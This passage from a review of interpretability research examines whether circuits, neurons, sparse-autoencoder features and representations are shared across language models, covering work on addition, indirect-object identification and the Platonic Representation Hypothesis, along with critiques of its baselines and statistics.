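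Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues described, because they lower the score of the correct name, but they help in Pythia, where they lower the score of the wrong name.

### One behaviour, several circuits

Rai and colleagues tested whether a single circuit implies a single mechanism. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and ask what is in one of them. They then searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

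| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and box circuits each failed on the other's task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two scored well on both. Almost all of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that a set of prompts shares one mechanism.

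The researchers then looked for the same problem within single behaviours. They wrote 32 variants of four behaviours, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule for the right answer the same. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

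| Behaviour | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred both ways, 86 transferred one way and 7 did not transfer at all. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that behaviour. Sequence completion, the behaviour that induction heads carry out, transferred every time in all three models, although it had only three variants. Indirect-object identification, whose algorithm looked stable in Pythia, transferred both ways in only 3 of 21 pairs.

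These results don't contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, because the two teams compared different things. In Rai and colleagues' study, a circuit is a set of particular connections, so circuits would fail to transfer if a model used one group of name-mover heads for active sentences and another for passive ones, even if both groups carried out the same steps. A failure in only one direction is even weaker evidence of different mechanisms, because a circuit for sentences with three people may include everything needed for two people plus something extra. The two-person circuit would then fail on three-person sentences.

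Some failures were large, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved apart. The model evidently uses different components for different positions, and a circuit found on first-item prompts would miss many of them.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution patterns, then searching for a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and these still need testing.

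### How language models add

Researchers disagree more about addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' activity for a number *a* fits a combination of a straight line and four circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

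They call this a generalised helix. For 37 + 25, turning the circle of period 10 by 7 steps and then 5 gives the final digit, 2, and the circle of period 100 gives 62. As in modular addition, using several periods helps rule out wrong answers close to the right one.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix is to patch a fitted helix into a prompt with a different number. This raised the logit of the answer matching the helix by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

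Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm known from small networks trained on modular addition, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The clock and pizza algorithms differ in how a network combines its two inputs, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge they could not isolate. They show circles before the step and a circle for the sum after it, which is consistent with more than one way of combining the inputs. They also found that the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they accept that the clock could be one method among several.

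In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than a single algorithm. One neuron, for example, most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05. Kantamneni and Tegmark followed their choice of models, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two papers.

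The disagreement may be partly about description. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 2 applies a heuristic, but it can also be reading one point on the circle of period 10. Stander and colleagues' account in terms of cosets and Chughtai and colleagues' account in terms of matrices overlapped in a similar way. The two accounts of addition still differ on whether the model first represents the whole sum and then reads the answer from it. Patching in a helix for the sum provides evidence that GPT-J does this, and less clear evidence that Llama does.

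Other researchers describe still other schemes:

- Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, find a separate circle for each digit. They began from the observation that models' errors are often scattered across the digits of an answer and don't cluster around its true value.
- Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combines parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum while another looks up memorised facts. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate of the sum, combined with the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, gives 95.
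- *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, of which the months of the year are an example. Features found on addition problems, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, could steer the model's answers to cyclic questions.

A small network trained only on a 12-number clock uses waves that repeat every 12 numbers. For cyclic concepts, Llama apparently reuses its existing method for adding in base 10, although that method's periods of 5 and 10 don't fit a cycle of 12. The mechanism behind a behaviour can therefore depend on what else the model has learned.

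These studies make it hard to say that addition has one known mechanism. Models that split numbers into tokens differently probably can't all use the same one. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, receives each digit as a separate token and has to assemble the number before adding. But the studies don't show that each model has its own algorithm, because they used different methods and described the computation in different amounts of detail.

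### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether more careful testing would yield a single explanation of each model. They used networks small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

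They first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then listed the ways each circuit's units could be read as logic gates consistent with their activity, an average of 536 per circuit and 45,543 in all.

Méloux and colleagues then started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They counted an algorithm as present if overwriting the chosen units always changed the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding value would change the algorithm's output. They tried two candidate algorithms and found both, in 159 different placements.

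When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This resembles the contravariance principle, except that it concerns explanations of one network rather than solutions to one task.

The counts overstate the problem somewhat. Many of the explanations probably differ only slightly, and XOR has just four input combinations on which an explanation can fail. But researchers often test circuits in language models narrowly too. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts from one generator for indirect-object identification. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

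Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable when the goal is to fix one model, but it doesn't help show that two models work alike. If thousands of explanations fit each network, a researcher looking for one that fits both has a good chance of finding it, even if the networks have nothing special in common.

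### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid this problem by asking whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it. They start from the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism intact. It then checks whether each network's activity is closer, up to a linear map, to its own variant or to the other network. If the variant is almost always closer, the mechanisms probably differ. If the result is a coin toss, the method treats them as the same. With two such checks in each of *n* trials, and *s* checks in which the variant was closer,

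$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Suppose there are 10 trials and the variant is closer in 14 of the 20 checks. Congruity is then 0.6. It would be 1 if the variant were closer in 10 checks and 0 if it were closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted to detect duplicates. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

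This test is valuable because most methods for comparing networks have never been tested on cases with known answers. But it was easier than the real problem, because the 100 networks for each algorithm were all variants of one hand-coded transformer. Networks that learn an algorithm independently may represent its steps quite differently.

On indirect-object identification, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This difference agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but the families also differ in their training data and design, either of which could make their activity less alike. A useful control would be a behaviour for which both families are known to use the same mechanism. Intermediate values are also hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text with its identification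 of parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, although those two behaviours are unlikely to share an entire algorithm.

### Which properties should carry over

"The same circuit" can mean several things, and Trott separates five properties that might generalise from one model to another:

- function, or what a component does;
- development, or when in training it appears;
- position, or which layer it is in;
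- relations, or how it interacts with other components;
- configuration, or where it lies in the space of possible weights.

Trott studied when heads that attend to the previous token develop and where they appear in the network, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. At every size, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they play the same causal role.

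Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split in two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, Wilam measured the share of neurons responding to the construct that did not also respond to its keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment. The rankings of constructs by this share correlated between the models at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages. Wilam attributes the rankings to the task and the layers to the model. Comparing only two models can't show which difference between them caused the peaks to occur in different layers, or whether the rankings would be similar in a third model.

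Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to generalise are those that work directly on tokens and clearly help predict the next one. Induction heads fit this description because text is full of repetition. Indirect object identification is a category that people defined, and a model may not treat all such sentences as one kind of problem. The transfer results are consistent with Trott's suggestion, although Trott made it partly because induction heads had already been found in many models.

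### Choosing the prompts and the models

In the grid-cell dispute, whether grids appeared depended largely on the choice of place-cell targets. Circuit researchers make a similar choice when they write their prompts. The dispute also showed why it matters how many designs a team tries and what its interventions test.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Models | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Repeated random tokens | 34 models from one laboratory, then Pythia | Remove heads, in small models only |
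| Indirect-object identification | Mostly one kind of sentence about two people | Pythia and GPT-2 | Patch each step, in several sizes of Pythia |
| Addition | Two numbers, one token each | Three models, one of them in detail | Patch the number codes, but not the step that combines them |

Tigges and colleagues chose behaviours that small models can perform and that other researchers had already explained. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to interpret. Both choices are sensible, but they make clean results more likely. Llama solved 98% of the addition problems and GPT-J only 80.5%, yet the helix account fits Llama less well. A general claim about how language models add should give Llama at least as much weight as GPT-J.

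A large number of models can also make convergence look broader than it is. Pythia's seeds and sizes provide dozens of networks, but they all come from one recipe, like Banino and colleagues' 100 retrainings with the same targets. The Pythia networks show that this recipe reliably produces certain attention heads. To find out what the training text itself requires, researchers would have to keep the text fixed and vary the design far more widely, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for path integration.

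Olsson and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with blended keys. They changed the architecture but kept the text the same, and in-context learning appeared earlier, or appeared in models that had lacked it. For indirect-object identification, one could train models on identical text with different ways of encoding position, then patch the same three steps in each. If the steps were present in every model, the case that the text requires this mechanism would be much stronger than it is now.

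## Features and representations shared across language models

Describing a circuit takes so much work that researchers have compared only a few across models. Comparing activity is much faster. Researchers run two models on the same text and use a program to check whether parts of one respond like parts of the other. These comparisons give some idea of whether an explanation of one model is likely to apply to another, but they don't show that the two models compute in the same way.

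### Single neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They deliberately chose these conditions to favour finding similar neurons. They recorded every neuron in the MLP layers over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they then found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

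With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high even if no neuron is a real counterpart. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copy. If a random mixture matches a neuron as well as any real neuron does, the two copies may share information, but they don't share units. Writing ρ for a correlation with a real neuron and ρ̄ for one with a mixture, the excess correlation of neuron *i* is

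$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where *M* is the set of other copies. A neuron whose best match averages 0.75, against 0.2 for mixtures, has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

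Most of these neurons are easy to interpret. Some respond to one word, to medical text or to a comma in the previous position, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron. The copies also arrange types of neurons similarly across their layers. Neurons that raise the scores of a group of related tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, until a sudden shift near the end to neurons that lower such scores. Gurnee and colleagues found this in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and largely the same pattern in five larger Pythia models. Networks can therefore have similar types of neurons at similar depths even when few of their individual neurons match.

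In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

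Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing them might do more damage whether or not other models share them. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with weights of similar size.

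### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons may simply be the wrong units to compare. Many respond to several unrelated things, and a model can represent one concept as a pattern across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that researchers train to find such patterns. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activity *x* from a few entries in a long learned list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

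TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each position in *z* is called a latent. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it, and hope that it corresponds to a feature the model uses.

According to Nandan and colleagues, Michael Lan and colleagues used SAEs to compare language models and found significant alignment between the models' features. Interpreting such a result requires knowing how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on one layer of one model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a distinct latent in the other to maximize total similarity.

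Each latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Only 42% of latents were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

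All the SAEs for a given layer described the same activity, so these differences came from training the SAEs. Not all the unshared latents were noise. One responded to articles and other common words in legal text, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded instead to punctuation and short connecting words.

The overlap fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training. SAEs that use a penalty to keep most latents inactive, instead of TopK, agreed more. These differences may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of that kind, found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. Features that seem to match across that collection may do so partly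 for this reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs.

Two models can have similar feature spaces even if their latents don't match one to one. Suppose a layer's activity for a red square is the sum of a "red" pattern and a "square" pattern, and the same holds for red circles, blue squares and blue circles. One SAE might learn a latent for each colour and each shape, and activate two for each object. Another might learn a latent for each of the four combinations, and activate one. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly with latents that are easy to describe, but no latent in one has the same meaning as any latent in the other. Paulo and Belrose accordingly treat an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up the activity rather than a complete list of what the model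 uses.

Agreement between SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds is the right baseline for comparing SAEs from two different models. For example, 25% of latents might match across the two models. If only 30% match across seeds, the models might be nearly as alike as the method can detect. If 90% match across seeds, the 25% would suggest a large difference.

SAE comparisons also need an untrained baseline, as in vision. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what each latent responds to, then scored each description by how well it picked out the tokens that activate the latent. In many settings, and especially for the larger models, the scores for random transformers were close to those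 for trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only when they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random transformer still gives the word "lion" much the same code each time, so an SAE can learn a "lion" latent from a network that has learned nothing. Two random transformers could both yield a "lion" latent, and it would be a mistake to call this a shared mechanism. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. If *pₜ* is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token *t*, its entropy is

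$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as latents responded to more varied tokens, but stayed low in random models. So matching features are better evidence of shared learning if they come from later layers and respond to many different words with something in common.

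### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim of convergence, which concerns whole representations. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities (such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world that produces them.

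To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave one of them 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the other the captions. For each image they found the ten other images whose representations were closest, and for each caption the ten closest captions. Their score is the average overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *k* is 10, and *N* is the set of neighbours in model A or B. Nobody knows which layers should match, so they compared every pair of layers and kept the best score.

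The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

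They suggest three causes:

- fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, which is the contravariance principle again;
- larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one;
- networks prefer simple solutions, and larger networks may prefer them more strongly.

Only the need to solve many tasks comes from the tasks themselves. Capacity is a property of the architecture, and the preference for simplicity is an inductive bias. The capacity argument also assumes there is a single best representation. If several are equally good, a larger model can reach any of them.

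Huh and colleagues prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. The best such network makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one caption, images and their captions have the same probabilities. The best image network and the best text network then represent the same similarities.

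The result depends on that one-to-one relation. Suppose a garage, a red car and a blue car each appear with probability 0.1. The garage appears with the red car with probability 0.03 and with the blue car with probability 0.01. An image network should give the garage a similarity of log 3 to the red car and 0 to the blue one. If captions call both cars "car", that word has probability 0.2, and a text network can learn only one similarity for both, log(0.04/0.02), or log 2. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they used longer captions, which carry more of the information in the image, the alignment increased.

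### Chance levels that rise with size

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first measured convergence with centred kernel alignment (CKA) and found only a very weak trend, before turning to neighbour overlap. It attributes the weak trend to CKA's strictness, since CKA also counts how far apart unrelated things are. The exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter, but if models converge under one reasonable measure and hardly at all under another, anyone claiming convergence needs to specify what is converging.

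Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher by chance. Suppose two unrelated networks each have *d* independent units of equal variance, and we compare them on *n* inputs. Their linear CKA should be zero but comes out at about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, the chance level is 0.8. Real units are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width. Depth also matters when only the best-matching pair of layers is counted. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score among them will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if none of the layers are related. Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

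To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole search over layers 200 times. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe the global convergence as largely gone, which is a little too strong because a correlation of 0.45 is still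 a trend.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from the layers that score highest by chance, which may not be the layers that match best when the captions are in the right order. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3, and a large one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model appears less aligned. For the LLaMA-1 models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from features of each model on its own, so the drop is poor evidence about agreement between models. When they compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They regard global convergence as an open question.

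*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models increasingly agree on relations between inputs at both small and large scales, even after calibration. However, its large-scale measure mostly repeats the small-scale one. The large-scale measure compares minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs using the shortest total length of connections. Shi and colleagues prove that such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared.

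Shuffling also doesn't replace an untrained baseline. It shows what score to expect if the two sets of representations are unrelated, but even an untrained language model's representations are related to its input. Captions that share words will tend to have similar representations, and their images will often be alike. To find out how much of the 0.16 comes from learning, researchers would have to run the same comparison with untrained language models.

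### More examples and finer distinctions

Comparing each example's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 examples is a coarse test of whether two models have similar representations. If only one other picture in the collection shows a car, it will be the car's nearest neighbour in both models, even if their representations otherwise differ. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the number of neighbours at 10 and enlarged the collection. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. When the collection contains many cars, a car's nearest neighbour might be one in the same pose in the vision model and one of the same make in the language model.

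Overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours among millions lie much closer than ten among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree that they were testing finer distinctions, but the finer test didn't remove all agreement. In their control, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Image and text models seem to form the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

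Better language models may not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them. When they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, recent models did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Language models' representations are much more similar to one another than to those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues took images from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and gave language models long captions for them. They measured the distances between each model's representations of the captions, then correlated these distances across models. For six language models from different families, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. This is strong evidence that the models have similar representations, at a level of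 detail where vision and language models differ. It doesn't show that the models compute those representations in the same way. Huang and colleagues modified a vision transformer so that its measured similarity to the original changed greatly while its outputs barely changed.

Alignment also depends on the test inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data run through it, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all the alignment. The vision studies had the same problem with correlated stimuli. If the captions fall into a few obvious topics, any two models that can tell the topics apart will agree.

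### Language models are not independent samples

Language models have closely connected histories, unlike the lineages that each evolved fins. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, and nearly all of them are transformers trained with similar methods. Simon and colleagues' point about best practices applies especially strongly here. Some developers also use distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A distilled model may resemble its teacher because it was trained on the teacher's outputs, even if the task allows many other solutions.

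The models compared in these studies were not always independent. The 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues tested included only three families of language model: BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA. OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA, so those two were similar by design. Huh and colleagues found that the vision models most aligned with language models were versions of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. The CLIP models' alignment fell after further training on image labels alone. In that case, at least, some of the similarity came from a shared source of training data.

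A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If the results from any two of *n* models have a correlation of *r*, an average over all of them is only as informative as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent models. For 55 models, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about nine, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about two. Nobody knows the right value for language models, but adding more models of the same kind will not help much if it is high.

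Shared origins weaken evidence for convergence more than evidence against it. Gurnee and colleagues found few matching neurons among models that differed only in their random seeds, and models that also differ in data and design would presumably have fewer still. But when two models trained on similar text have similar representations, the similarity could come from the text, the design or the task. To separate these causes, researchers could vary the design while keeping the text fixed, and train models on texts that don't overlap. They could also check whether a result holds without distilled models. Koepke and colleagues did this when they looked at the trend in recent models, and their result didn't change.

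### What can be carried from one model to another

People who study the internals of language models, often to make them safer, would like not to start over with each new model. That depends on whether models share features and circuits, which Chughtai and colleagues call strong universality, or only principles, which they call weak universality.

| Finding in one model | Under strong universality | Under weak universality |
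|---|---|---|
| A feature for medical text | Look up its counterpart | Expect the concept, perhaps split across several features |
| A circuit for one behaviour | Reuse the circuit after matching its parts | Treat it as a hypothesis and test every step again |
| The layer where a concept is clearest | Start at the corresponding depth | Search all the layers |
| A detector for unwanted behaviour | Transfer it, then check it | Train and test a new one |

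Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if universality largely holds, researchers might compile a periodic table of circuits to consult when they interpret a new model. If low-level details differ in every model, working them out by hand makes less sense, and automated methods that track higher-level representations become more worthwhile.

So far the evidence favours weak universality, with some strong exceptions. Induction heads and the small share of universal neurons are good candidates for a catalogue of components shared across models. Most neurons are not good candidates, and SAE features can't be until researchers can get the same ones twice from a single model. Wilam concludes from the two code models that a list of the concepts with dedicated neurons in one model is a useful guide to another, but that any method that depends on a particular layer has to find the right layer again in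 the new model.

A close linear match would allow something in between. Suppose a detector computes a score *w* · *x* from model A's activity *x*, and a matrix *M* predicts *x* from model B's activity *y*. Then

$$w\cdot x \approx w\cdot (My) = (M^{\top}w)\cdot y$$

so *M*ᵀ*w* should work as a detector in model B, even if the two models have no neurons in common. Neighbour overlap doesn't guarantee that such a map exists. A map that predicts most of the activity can also miss the one direction the detector needs, particularly if the unwanted behaviour is rare in the text used to fit it. And because a model may not use information that a detector can read, anyone who wants to control the behaviour has to test the intervention again in each model.
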